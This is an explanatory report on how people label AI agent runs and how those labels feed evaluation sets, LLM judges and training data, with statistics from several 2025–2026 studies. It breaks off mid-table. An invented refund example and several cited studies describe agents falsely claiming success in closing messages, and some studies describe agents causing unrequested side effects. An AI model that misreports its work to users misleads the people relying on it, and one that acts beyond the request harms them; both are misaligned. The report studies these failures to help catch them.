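# Human labels on AI agent runs and their use in evaluation sets, LLM judges and training

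## What people record about an agent run and where the labels go

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order database, to work through a task in many steps with little human direction. Software logs each attempt. The people who build and study agents read these logs and write down whether the agent did the job, how good the work was, where and why it went wrong, and what should have happened instead. Teams use these notes, called human labels, to test new versions of an agent, build automated graders and train the agent itself, so a careless label can harm more than one of these uses.

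### What a run contains

A *run* is the full record of one attempt at a task. It includes every message, tool call and tool result, and often the model's written reasoning. Researchers also call it a "trajectory", "trace" or "transcript". *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 labelled runs by web-browsing agents, represents a run as the sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ. Each o is an observation of the browser, each r is the agent's reasoning, and each a is the action that leads to the next observation. The sequence ends with an observation of the browser rather than a remark by the agent.

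A *step* is one recorded action or message within a run, but studies define its size differently. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats one agent turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action, as a step. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) counts each call to a model or a tool, which it calls a "span". *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool that reads six log formats, some of which yield a flat list of messages and others a nested tree of decisions, delegations and tool calls. Findings about a given step number therefore may not carry over from one study to another.

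The rest of this explanation uses an invented run as an example. A customer has ordered a toaster for $58 and a kettle for $34. She wants to cancel the kettle and have the money refunded to her card.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer makes her request |
| 2 | The agent checks her identity |
| 3 | The agent fetches the order, which lists the toaster first and the kettle second |
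| 4 | The agent calls the cancellation tool with the toaster's item number |
| 5 | The agent tells the customer that the cancellation went through |
| 6 | The agent looks up the refund options: card or store credit |
| 7 | The agent issues $58 in store credit |
| 8 | The agent tells the customer that the kettle is cancelled and the money is on its way to her card |

Grading a chatbot answer means reading one answer, but here the grader has to read eight steps, and real runs are usually longer. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps in total, or about 35 per run. The annotators in *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes for each customer-support run, even though a model had already flagged the suspect steps.

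Mistakes also carry forward. The wrong item number at step 4 made the refund at step 7 $58 instead of $34. Among the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, the median step was 7 for the error that decided the outcome, around 12 for the point past recovery, and around 16 for the first outward sign of trouble. Someone who works backwards from the first visible symptom may therefore have to check many steps to find the error.

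An agent's actions can also have side effects, such as a cancelled toaster order, that the customer can't ignore as she could a bad chatbot answer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications, and only the writes change anything in the outside system. In the example, step 3 is a read, steps 4 and 7 are writes, and steps 5 and 8 are communications. The grader has to check the communications against the writes.

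The agent's last message is the least reliable guide to whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A failed run that a person or program accepts as a success is a *false success*, and a confident closing message is often the cause. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines public runs on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The agent claimed completion in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated user could check the state independently. Advani sorted the messages with text patterns, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a 200-run sample.

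An agent can also reach a correct result through a poor process. Huang and colleagues show a run that answers a quiz question correctly after eight wasted search cycles. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 review customer-service runs that the older τ-bench had scored as successes. It found violations, such as breaking policy or misinforming customers, in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the agent's model and the domain. Anyone setting up a labelling project has to decide whether "success" covers only the end state or also the steps that led to it.

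### Four labels for one run

An annotator who has read the example, and has looked at the order database, might record the following.

| Label | What the annotator writes |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail |
| Rating | Fit with the request: 1 out of 5. Efficiency: 4 out of 5 |
| Failure explanation | Step 4, wrong item: the agent used the first item number on the order without matching it to the kettle. Step 7, wrong refund method: the agent chose store credit although the customer had asked for her card. The closing message hides both errors |
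| Corrected outcome | Kettle cancelled, toaster still on order, $34 back on the card. Step 4 should cancel the kettle's item number, and step 7 should refund $34 to the card |

A *verdict* records whether the run, or one step of it, was correct. Labellers need rules for deciding this, because the same run can fail under a strict rule and pass under a looser one. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers and phones, fails any run whose answer the agent did not obtain or verify through the environment, even if the answer is right.

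A *rating* is a graded label for some quality of the run. The toaster run scores well on efficiency because the agent wasted little effort, even though the result was wrong. This is a good reason not to average ratings into a verdict. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by rating only successful runs. They rate efficiency and how well the actions matched the user's intent, each at 0, 0.5 or 1.

The *failure explanation* gives the location, type and cause of the error. Labelling schemes differ most here. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) records the responsible role in the system, the root step and a supporting rationale. *SearchAuditor* (2026) allows exactly one root cause per run, the earliest error that established the failure, which would be step 4 in the example. Sun and colleagues let annotators tag several types of error at once. In the example, repairing step 4 alone would still leave the refund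 in the wrong place, so an annotator who may name only one step has to leave out part of the explanation.

A *corrected outcome* is the better answer, action or end state that the annotator supplies. MLflow's *Ground Truth Expectations*, the documentation for an open-source toolkit, distinguishes feedback, which evaluates what happened, from expectations, which record what should have happened. In *SearchAuditor*, the annotators write a repair directive and split it into three to five requirements that any valid repair must meet, which allows for more than one good repair.

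Commercial and open-source tools use much the same fields. Label Studio's *New Templates and Tutorials for Evaluating Agentic AI Traces* describes a form where annotators give each turn a pass or fail, issue tags, a severity and free text on what the agent should have done instead. *Annotation Queues*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes yes/no, category, score and text labels, with space for reasoning.

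### From labels to tests, judges and training data

The first destination for labels is an *evaluation set*, a fixed collection of tasks or runs with a way of scoring them, which a team uses to compare versions of an agent or of a grader. To turn the toaster run into a test case, the team restores the order to its state at step 1, gives a new version of the agent the same request, and checks the database afterwards. The team must have the corrected outcome, because it supplies the pass conditions: kettle cancelled, toaster untouched, $34 on the card, no store credit. According to Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*, a logged run with such an expectation is already a test case. The verdict and the explanation help the team decide whether the case is worth including, but they are not used for scoring.

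The conditions need to be exact. Anthropic's guide includes an example refund test, written for a different request. It checks, among other things, that the refund went through and was at most $100, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation. The toaster run could satisfy all of those conditions. The guide also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. In this case, the test should check the kettle, the toaster and the money, but not the order of the lookups.

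Many tasks have no database to check, so teams use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads a run and returns a verdict, a rating or an explanation. A team builds one by writing instructions with worked examples, or by training the model on labelled runs. The toaster run is a useful example because its closing message is false, and a judge can miss an agent's false statements. Lù and colleagues describe a judge that accepted a run in which the agent wrote in its reasoning that a search filter was in place, though it had not applied one. For a pass/fail judge, the team needs the run and the verdict. The failure explanation becomes the *critique*, the written reasoning behind the verdict: "Fail. The order record has the toaster cancelled and store credit issued, which contradicts the closing message." For a judge that scores efficiency, the team also needs the rating.

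The third use is training the agent. A verdict alone is enough to filter runs, keeping the successes as examples to imitate and discarding the toaster run. To learn from the failure itself, the team needs the corrected outcome in the form of better actions. The annotation tool described in Potato's *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data* lets a person rewrite the steps, then exports a pair with the task as the prompt, the corrected run as the chosen response and the original run as the rejected one. An unedited run produces no pair. Training then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Langfuse's *Corrected Outputs* similarly lets experts record what the model should have written, which can be exported with the original input.

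A pair can also cover a single step. In *BOUND* (2026), a method for training search agents, both continuations share the question, earlier actions and evidence, and differ only in the agent's next action. In the example, the shared part would be steps 1 to 3, the chosen continuation would cancel the kettle, and the rejected one would cancel the toaster. Single-step pairs avoid a problem with editing a whole run, where any tool results after step 4 still belong to the old run because nobody has executed the corrected steps. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the explanation. It leaves the wrong action visible to the agent, inserts a message that it was wrong, and trains the agent to produce a critique followed by the corrected action. The labels came from a language model with access to the reference answers, but a person could fill in the same fields.

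### Why building runs and testing runs must stay apart

Suppose a team writes instructions for a judge, tries it on 100 labelled runs, reads its mistakes and rewrites the instructions until most of the mistakes are gone. The judge's agreement with the labels on those runs now largely measures how closely the team has fitted the instructions to them. In the extreme case, the instructions include the toaster run as an example labelled "fail", and the judge's verdict on that run is no evidence of how well it judges. To find out how the judge will do on new runs, the team needs to test it on labelled runs that weren't used to build it.

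Dividing the runs at random does not quite achieve this, because agents usually attempt each task several times. If seven attempts at the kettle request go into the building set and an eighth goes into the test set, the judge may already have the answer. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) report that none of their 32 audit runs had appeared in development, but 16 of the 26 tasks behind them had, through other attempts. *AgentRewardBench* splits by task instead, with 51 tasks for development and 300 for testing. Advani also splits by task in one evaluation of his detectors, which he calls the cleanest.

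The rule applies to the agent as well as the judge. A team can use the toaster run as a test case or a training pair, but if it uses the run as both, the next version of the agent may pass the test because it was trained on the answer.

### Measuring annotators and judges

Two annotators independently give verdicts on 100 runs.

| | B: success | B: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **A: success** | 60 | 6 |
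| **A: failure** | 6 | 28 |

They agree on 88 runs, so their raw agreement is 88%. Some of that would happen by luck. Each annotator calls 66% of the runs successes, and if both handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would agree on success 0.66 × 0.66 = 43.6% of the time and on failure 0.34 × 0.34 = 11.6% of the time, or 55.1% in all after rounding. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually fill:

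kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) ≈ 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Huang and colleagues report it because raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most labels are the same. Suppose two annotators label 100 runs, agree on 86 successes and 2 failures, and disagree on the other 12, with each calling 6 of those a success. Raw agreement is 88%, but kappa is only about 0.18, because two people who label nearly every run a success would agree on most runs by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, applies a similar correction and also handles more than two annotators, missing labels and graded ratings.

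Twelve runs remain in dispute. The *gold label* is the human label that everyone treats as true once the disagreements are settled, and the method of settling them can move the results. Lù and colleagues had their annotators talk until they reached a clear answer. Sun and colleagues used three annotators per run and sent every split to two senior reviewers, who deliberated and did not simply take the majority. Software defaults can be cruder. When Datadog's tool exports yes/no labels from several annotators, it takes a majority vote and breaks ties in favour of "true". With two annotators and a label named "success", all twelve disputed runs would become successes, and the agent's success rate would be 72%. (The same product has a separate review screen that leaves ties blank for a person to fill in.)

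Suppose discussion instead changes all twelve to failures. The gold labels are then 60 successes and 40 failures, and a judge reads the same runs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **60 true successes** | 55 | 5 |
| **40 true failures** | 15 | 25 |

*Precision* is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded (55 of 70, or 79%). *Recall* is the share of true successes that the judge passes (55 of 60, or 92%). *Specificity* is the share of true failures that the judge fails (25 of 40, or 62.5%). The judge matches the gold label on 80 of the 100 runs, but it passes 15 of the 40 failures.

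Which number matters most depends on how the judge is used. Lù and colleagues put precision first because they want to use the runs for training. If the judge passes a failed run, the agent is trained to imitate it, whereas rejecting a successful run only wastes data. For a team that wants to catch toaster runs before customers complain, specificity matters most. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the judge keeps the same recall and specificity but the agent succeeds on only 20 runs in 100, the judge will pass about 18 good runs and 30 bad ones, and precision falls to 38%. The judge also misestimates the success rate. When the true rate is 60%, it reports 70%, an error that a small human-labelled sample can help correct.

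### What different studies can show

When several people, or a person and a judge, label the same runs, their agreement shows how repeatable a label is, but not whether it is right. Li and colleagues used two language models as annotators and found that merging all 24 labels into one raised the overlap from 0.982 to 0.986, even though this removed every distinction between the labels. Agreement also depends on what the annotators label. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an automated verifier agreed with people consistently less on the process than on the outcome.

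Studies of annotators examine how people arrive at a label. Those that vary the working conditions can test, for instance, whether a model's draft changes what a person marks. Audits recheck the tasks and scoring in existing evaluation sets. They can prove that a particular test is faulty, but a few faulty tests are weak evidence about the rest.

Experiments in building judges compare instructions, examples or training methods against the same human labels, so their results depend on the quality of those labels and on how well the data were kept separate. Statistical theory shows how far a small human sample can correct a judge's scores, under assumptions about how the team drew the sample. Training experiments come closest to showing that a type of label causes an improvement. Zeng and colleagues, for example, held the runs and annotations fixed and varied only what the agent learned from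 the steps marked wrong. Many such experiments use labels written by models, though, so their results may not hold for human labels. Reports on deployed agents cover real customers and refunds but seldom include a comparison group.

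## How well people and LLM judges agree on whether a run succeeded

When two trained people independently judge whether a run succeeded, they disagree on between one in ten and one in six runs. The best LLM judges of mid-2026 match the gold label on about nine runs in ten. Most judges accept failed runs far more often than they reject successful ones. On the runs people find hardest to judge, the best LLM judge is wrong 30% of the time, and the weakest catch almost none of the failures.

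Four studies measured both people and LLM judges. *AgentRewardBench* covers agents that browse the web, and *OSReward* covers agents that operate computers and phones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs on emulated Android phones for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read a user's images and then call tools, and compared their judge's verdicts with people's on 100 runs.

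| Study | Agreement between people | Approximate kappa | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 89.3% | 0.78 | 86% |
| Sun and colleagues | 83.3% | 0.66 | 89.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 88.4% | 0.77 | 90.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | 89% | 0.78 | 86% |

Some of these figures are calculated from published ones. The first three kappas were calculated by assuming that every annotator passed runs at the same rate as the gold labels. Ma and colleagues report kappa, and the 89% is calculated from it. For Lù and colleagues, the accuracy of about 86% is calculated from the precision, recall and success rates they report. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, but with two possible verdicts and 83.3% pairwise agreement, an ordinary alpha cannot exceed about 0.67, so the 0.797 is not comparable with alphas from other studies.

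The human and judge figures in the second row measure different things, so they don't show that judges beat people. The human figure compares two people, either of whom can be wrong, while the judge's figure compares one judge with a label that several people have already cleaned up. Sun and colleagues' three annotators were unanimous on 75% of the runs and split two to one on the rest, so on average an annotator sided with the majority 92% of the time. That is slightly generous to the annotators, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. The judges had an advantage too, since the team removed 109 runs with unresolved quality problems before scoring the judges. At 89.7%, the best judge agrees with the gold label about as well as one trained annotator does.

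In Ma and colleagues' study, the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, and the judge agreed with the experts' majority at 0.71. A majority of three is steadier than any one expert, so a judge as good as an expert should score above 0.78 against it. The judge is therefore behind the experts by more than the 0.07 difference between the two kappas.

### Web runs: strict rules and generous judges

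Lù and colleagues took 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, ranging from online shopping to IT service software, and had agents built on four language models attempt them. Six experts who research web agents read the screenshots, actions and reasoning in the resulting 1,302 runs. They answered three yes/no questions about each run: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress. An agent that buys several irrelevant products along with the right one gets a "yes" on side effects whether or not the task succeeded.

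The 89.3% agreement comes from a small part of this collection. A second annotator labelled only the GPT-4o agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark, about 100 in total. The figure covers only whether a run succeeded, not the other two questions. Agreement may be lower on the longer office tasks in the collection, where there is more to check.

The team then scored 12 judges, which differed in their language model and in what they read. Some received the agent's reasoning and actions with a final screenshot, others received a text version of the final page, and one received a summary of how the pages changed. GPT-4o reading the text version had the highest precision, 69.8%, with 83.1% recall. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall.

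Those percentages hide how similar the two methods are overall. About 295 of the 1,106 test runs succeeded, which gives roughly these counts:

| | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 130 | 32 | 162 |
| Best LLM judge | 50 | 106 | 156 |

The rules miss some real successes because somebody had to define success in advance. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, but its answer was marked as a failure because the rule accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". An agent that finds a different but equally valid product listing can also be marked as failing.

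How much a rule misses depends on what it checks. The rules recognised 92% of the successes on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, and 54% on WebArena. Wang and colleagues compared human labels with the rules of AndroidWorld, which inspect the state of the phone rather than the wording of an answer, and found that the rules had 98.6% precision and 87.2% recall. The low recall in *AgentRewardBench* is therefore stronger evidence against brittle text matching than against rules in general.

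The two kinds of error distort an agent's measured success rate in opposite directions. These are the rates on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | LLM judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge adds 19 points to Qwen2.5-VL's success rate but only 8 to GPT-4o's, so it ranks Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The rules give the same order, but the experts rank GPT-4o higher. Each rate is based on fewer than 80 runs, so the experts' ranking of these two agents is also somewhat uncertain. Still, a team could not correct these scores by subtracting the same amount from each one.

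The judge scores date from early 2025, and the 70% ceiling is no longer current. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, one of those judges, on their own runs. It reached 81.0% accuracy, while the best judge of 2026 reached 89.7% on the same runs, cutting the error rate by almost half.

### Computer and phone runs: a harder test for judges

Sun and colleagues generated new runs because runs taken from older benchmarks inherit those benchmarks' ambiguous tasks and faulty checks. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and roughly 800 passed review by other annotators. Agents from four model families then carried them out on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, in runs of up to 100 steps. Software removed the runs ruined by network failures or anti-bot blocks, which left 1,128 for people to label.

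The six annotators were computer science graduate students who had first tried the applications themselves. Three of them labelled each run, and each had to write a reason for the verdict. The 282 runs on which they disagreed went to the senior reviewers. After the team discarded the 109 problem runs, 1,019 remained, of which 440 were successes and 579 failures. The labelling, the review and a later recheck of the hard cases took about 800 hours of human time, or 47 minutes for each run in the final set.

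All 27 judges worked under the same conditions. Each read the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots, and then gave a verdict. Five of them show the range:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
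| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 89.5%, two runs behind the leader, so the study identifies a leading group but no clear winner. The table covers judges from spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 from May, and later models may do better.

The last column covers a subset of 284 hard runs, of which 30% succeeded and 70% failed. The three annotators had disagreed on most of them, and senior reviewers chose the subset after reviewing 373 candidates again. The judges' average accuracy falls to 52% on this subset. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reaches 69.7%, about the same as a program that marked every run as a failure. But Claude Opus 4.8 has some ability to tell successes from failures, because it gets about 70% of each right, while the program would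 get every success wrong.

When three annotators split two to one on a run, each agrees with the majority two-thirds of the time on average. The 69.7% score is therefore not obviously worse than that of one annotator working alone, though the comparison is rough because the reviewers did not always follow the majority. The weaker judges did worse, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every hard failure it was given.

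Judging the whole set once with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $100. That is little for an evaluation, but training may require judging millions of runs, which would be expensive at the same rate. The team trained cheaper judges, called OS-Shepherd, for use in training.

### Why judges accept false successes

Sun and colleagues used a language model to sort all the wrong verdicts by type, and people then checked its labels. In two-thirds of the errors, the judge passed a run in which the agent had stopped short of the goal. Wrongly passed runs outnumbered wrongly failed runs by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest.

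Two examples in *AgentRewardBench* show how this happens. In one, a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent finds the right cereal, puts it in the cart and reports what it found, but the judge writes that the agent has "purchased" it. In the other, the user wants the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opens the second product in the first row but states in its reasoning that this product is in the second row and second column, and the judge repeats the error.

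To find out what the verdicts depended on, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the judges' input and ran them again.

| Change to the input | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | 1.8 points lower | 11.6% |
| Agent's reasoning and actions both removed | 7.2 points lower | 22.7% |

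Running the same judge twice with some randomness in its output changes 6–9% of verdicts, so the screenshots have no more effect than that randomness. The text has a much larger effect. The team concludes that judges rely more on the agent's own account of events than on the screenshots, and that this is why a confident closing claim misleads them.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half goes a little beyond what the experiment showed. Judges became less accurate when they lost the agent's reasoning, so on average the reasoning helps them. Most of the drop in accuracy came from removing the list of actions, which records what the agent did and contains no claim about how well it went. A more direct test would change only the closing message, for instance by deleting "the kettle is cancelled" from the toaster run, and count how many previously missed failures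 the judge then catches.

Using several judges helps little because they tend to be wrong about the same runs. A majority vote among the top three gained about one point over the best single judge, at several times the cost. For 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but there is no way to tell which one from a vote.

### Some judges are too strict

LLM judges are often too lenient, but in Sun and colleagues' table GPT-5.2 was more often too strict. It wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and accepted only about 45 failed ones. This contradicts their statement that every judge's leading error is accepting an incomplete task.

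Wang and colleagues found that some LLM judges of phone-agent runs tended to reject successes and others to accept failures. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, with two to four labels per run, and talked through their disagreements. The team combined six ways of presenting a run to a judge, five of them older methods, with five language models. The resulting 30 judges had accuracies between 76% and 91%. For two of the models, the team examined the runs that at least four of the five older methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, including 30 successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, including 71 failures that the judges had accepted.

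The judges also erred for different reasons. The GPT-5-mini judges relied too much on the last screenshot, so they didn't recognize that a task was complete when the agent had finished it earlier in the run and then navigated away. The Qwen judges overlooked conditions in the request, such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot, or accepted half-finished work.

Whether a judge errs towards strictness or leniency depends on the method as well as the model. The sixth method, a simple one the researchers designed themselves, showed the judge up to 48 screenshots spread across the whole run and told it to be neither too strict nor too lenient. With this method, GPT-5-mini rejected about 24 successes and accepted about 62 failures, so it now leaned towards leniency. Its accuracy was 90.8%, which was higher than with four of the five older methods and statistically tied with the fifth.

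*CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of 272 labelled desktop runs from the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, gives a clear example of how instructions can affect an LLM judge. The team ran GLM-4.5V, the best judge in the study, with two prompts. With the first, it had to describe the screenshots and decide whether the task was done. With the second, it also had to look for redundant steps, the first error and better actions.

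| Prompt | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the task was done | 82.0% | 92.8% | 70.7% |
| Also look for errors and wasted steps | 80.1% | 77.0% | 83.5% |

Accuracy barely changed, but the balance between passing failed runs and failing successful ones changed a lot. A judge that has to list faults will find some, and it then fails runs that reached the goal through messy steps.

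Ma and colleagues deliberately built a strict judge. It passes a run only if the agent completed the task, followed the instructions, used its tools properly, caused no side effects and reported accurate information. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over two other models partly because it passed the fewest failed runs. On the 100 runs that three experts had labelled independently, it passed 2 of the 56 failures and rejected 12 of the 44 successes. The judge's labels therefore gave a success rate of 34%, compared with 44% from the experts' labels, and the team treats its published scores as lower bounds.

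A judge's precision matters most when a team is choosing training data, but it is a poor guide to how well the judge ranks agents. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each of the 30 judges reproduced the human ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. More accurate judges reproduced it better (a rank correlation of 0.89), but precision was unrelated to how well they reproduced it (0.00). A judge can achieve high precision by rejecting every doubtful run, which penalises some agents more than others. The worst judges placed an agent as many as 13 positions away from its human ranking. The correlations and the accuracy scores come from the same 931 runs, so the correlations may be somewhat weaker on other runs.

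When Ma and colleagues rescored all their runs with judges from two other companies, the order of the agents barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The agents' success rates ranged from 12% to 49%, and such a wide spread makes the order easier to preserve.

### Side effects, quality and single steps

Judges are much worse at detecting side effects than at judging success. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts marked possible side effects in about 7% of the test runs. The GPT-4o judge flagged more than three-quarters of all runs, and only 7.7% of its flags were right, which is hardly better than flagging runs at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged fewer runs, but 86% of its flags were still wrong and it missed more than half of the real cases. The wording of the question may partly explain these errors, since it asks whether actions "could" have side effects, and almost any unnecessary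 click could. Repetition is easier to see in a list of actions, and GPT-4o found 97% of those cases with 80% precision.

Sun and colleagues asked a similar question by rating successful runs on alignment and efficiency. For alignment, a run gets 1 if every action served the request, 0.5 if the agent did something extra that it reversed or that hardly mattered, and 0 if it did lasting harm, such as deleting emails that the user only wanted to read. An agent that cancels the kettle correctly, but first puts a second kettle in the customer's cart and removes it, would get 0.5. For efficiency, a run gets 1 if it takes a near-expert route, 0.5 if it has visible detours, and 0 if it is mostly trial and error.

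The team scored the judges by averaging how often they were right at each rating level. A judge that gives every run the same rating would score 50% on alignment and 33% on efficiency. Alignment had only two levels left after the team removed the single run rated 0. The best judges scored 59% on alignment, where they gave nearly every run the top rating, and 71% on efficiency. People may find these ratings hard too, but the 83.3% agreement is for verdicts and doesn't show whether they do.

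Single steps are also difficult to judge. *CUARewardBench* labels 346 steps as good if they make the run more likely to succeed and bad if they make it less likely. The annotators included bad steps from successful runs and good steps from failed ones, because a run's outcome does not determine whether each step was good. In the toaster run, which failed, fetching the order at step 3 was a good step, but a judge that infers step labels from the outcome would call it bad.

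The best judge was correct on 68% of the steps and 82% of the runs. Calling every step good would have scored 53% on the steps. The annotators chose steps that were meant to be difficult, namely good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable, so judges should do better than 68% on ordinary steps. The judge caught 45% of the bad steps when it saw the run only up to the step in question. When it saw the whole run, with a more demanding prompt, it caught 68% but accepted far fewer of the good ones.

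### Judges that can look for themselves

All of these judges had to work from a record of the run, which sometimes doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. In one *CUARewardBench* task, the agent compressed an image to under 600 KB as asked, but no screenshot showed the file size. A person or program with access to the computer could have checked it.

*AJ-Bench*, by Shi and colleagues (2026), tests judges that have this kind of access. Wang and colleagues describe the judge as able to inspect the environment in search, data-system and desktop tasks. In the toaster run, such a judge would open the order and see that the kettle was still on its way.

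It is unclear how much access to the environment would help. *CUARewardBench* examined 53 mistakes by its best judge and found only one in which the evidence was missing. In 19 cases the judge had the facts but reasoned badly, in 16 it misread a screenshot, in 9 it misunderstood what the agent had done, and in 8 it did not know the software well enough. Access could prevent some of the misreadings, because a file's contents are easier to read than a screenshot of them. It would do little in cases where the judge reached the correct conclusion and then reasoned its way to the wrong one.

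### How the choice of runs affects the scores

A gold label is either pass or fail, even when annotators disagreed. Sun and colleagues' annotators split on a quarter of the runs, and most of those runs now have a gold label that doesn't show the disagreement. A judge that disagrees with one of these labels loses as many points as a judge that misses an obvious failure. Some of the settled labels were also wrong. Senior reviewers rechecked the 373 candidates for the hard subset and corrected 18 labels, or about 5%. The error rate is probably lower among easier runs, but it still limits what anyone can conclude from a judge's last few points of accuracy. Publishing the individual votes with the gold labels would let other researchers score judges separately on the runs where people agreed.

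The team chose runs for the hard subset because people had disagreed about them, then raised the share of failures to expose lenient judges. The average of 52% is useful for comparing judges and finding out what misleads them, but it doesn't estimate how often a judge will be wrong on a company's ordinary runs. Selection can also make the runs easier, as in *CUARewardBench*, which left out every run of 25 steps or more, as well as tasks that nearly all or none of the agents could do.

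Finally, most of these collections contain roughly as many successes as failures, but real agents rarely produce such an even split. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 91.1% of successes and catches 88.9% of failures. If those rates held for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 runs the judge would fail 89 of the 100 bad ones and 80 of the 900 good ones. Nearly half of the runs it failed would therefore be good.

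## How well people and models find the step that went wrong

People who agree that a run failed often disagree about where it went wrong. In one collection of failed runs that average 156 steps, two annotators working separately chose the same step 40% of the time, and the best automated method matched the final human label 24% of the time. This is partly because a long run usually contains several mistakes, and there is more than one reasonable way to decide which one caused the failure.

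### Testing a mistake by undoing it

The usual starting point is a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′. The mistake at step t is a *decisive error* if

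Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

In other words, repairing that one action turns failure into success. If several steps pass the test, the earliest one gets the label.

Whether a run has a decisive error can depend on how the later steps adjust to a correction. If the agent otherwise carries on as before, the toaster run has no decisive error, because correcting only the wrong item at step 4 still leaves the refund as store credit, and correcting only the refund at step 7 still leaves the toaster cancelled.

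Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the later actions become correct too. Step 4 then passes the test, because step 7 is assumed to be correct as well. But under the same assumption, repairing a harmless slip at step 2 would also produce a success, and step 2 would get the label because it comes first. Annotators have to use their judgement to rule out such slips, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as looking for the most severe mistakes.

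Annotators usually imagine this test rather than run it. Running it would require a copy of the environment as it was at step t, a correct action to insert, and probably several attempts, because an agent may act differently each time.

### Labelling 184 failures by hand

Zhang and colleagues used the definition to label 184 failed runs, a dataset they call Who&When. The runs come from 127 systems in which several agents with different roles take turns to answer research questions. In 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps each, an algorithm assembled the team for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team that includes a web-browsing agent and a file-reading agent, and have up to 130 steps each.

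Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the responsible agent and the step that went wrong, explained the mistake, and noted whether they had any doubt. They then discussed every doubtful label until all three agreed, without a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked a colleague's labels, and they reopened any that looked inconsistent.

Labeling the failures took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts sometimes had to visit the websites in the log to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Depending on the expert, 15% to 30% of the labels were doubtful. Only one expert initially labeled each run, so the dataset doesn't show how often two experts would independently choose the same step.

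The team then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step in three ways. These are averages over the short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
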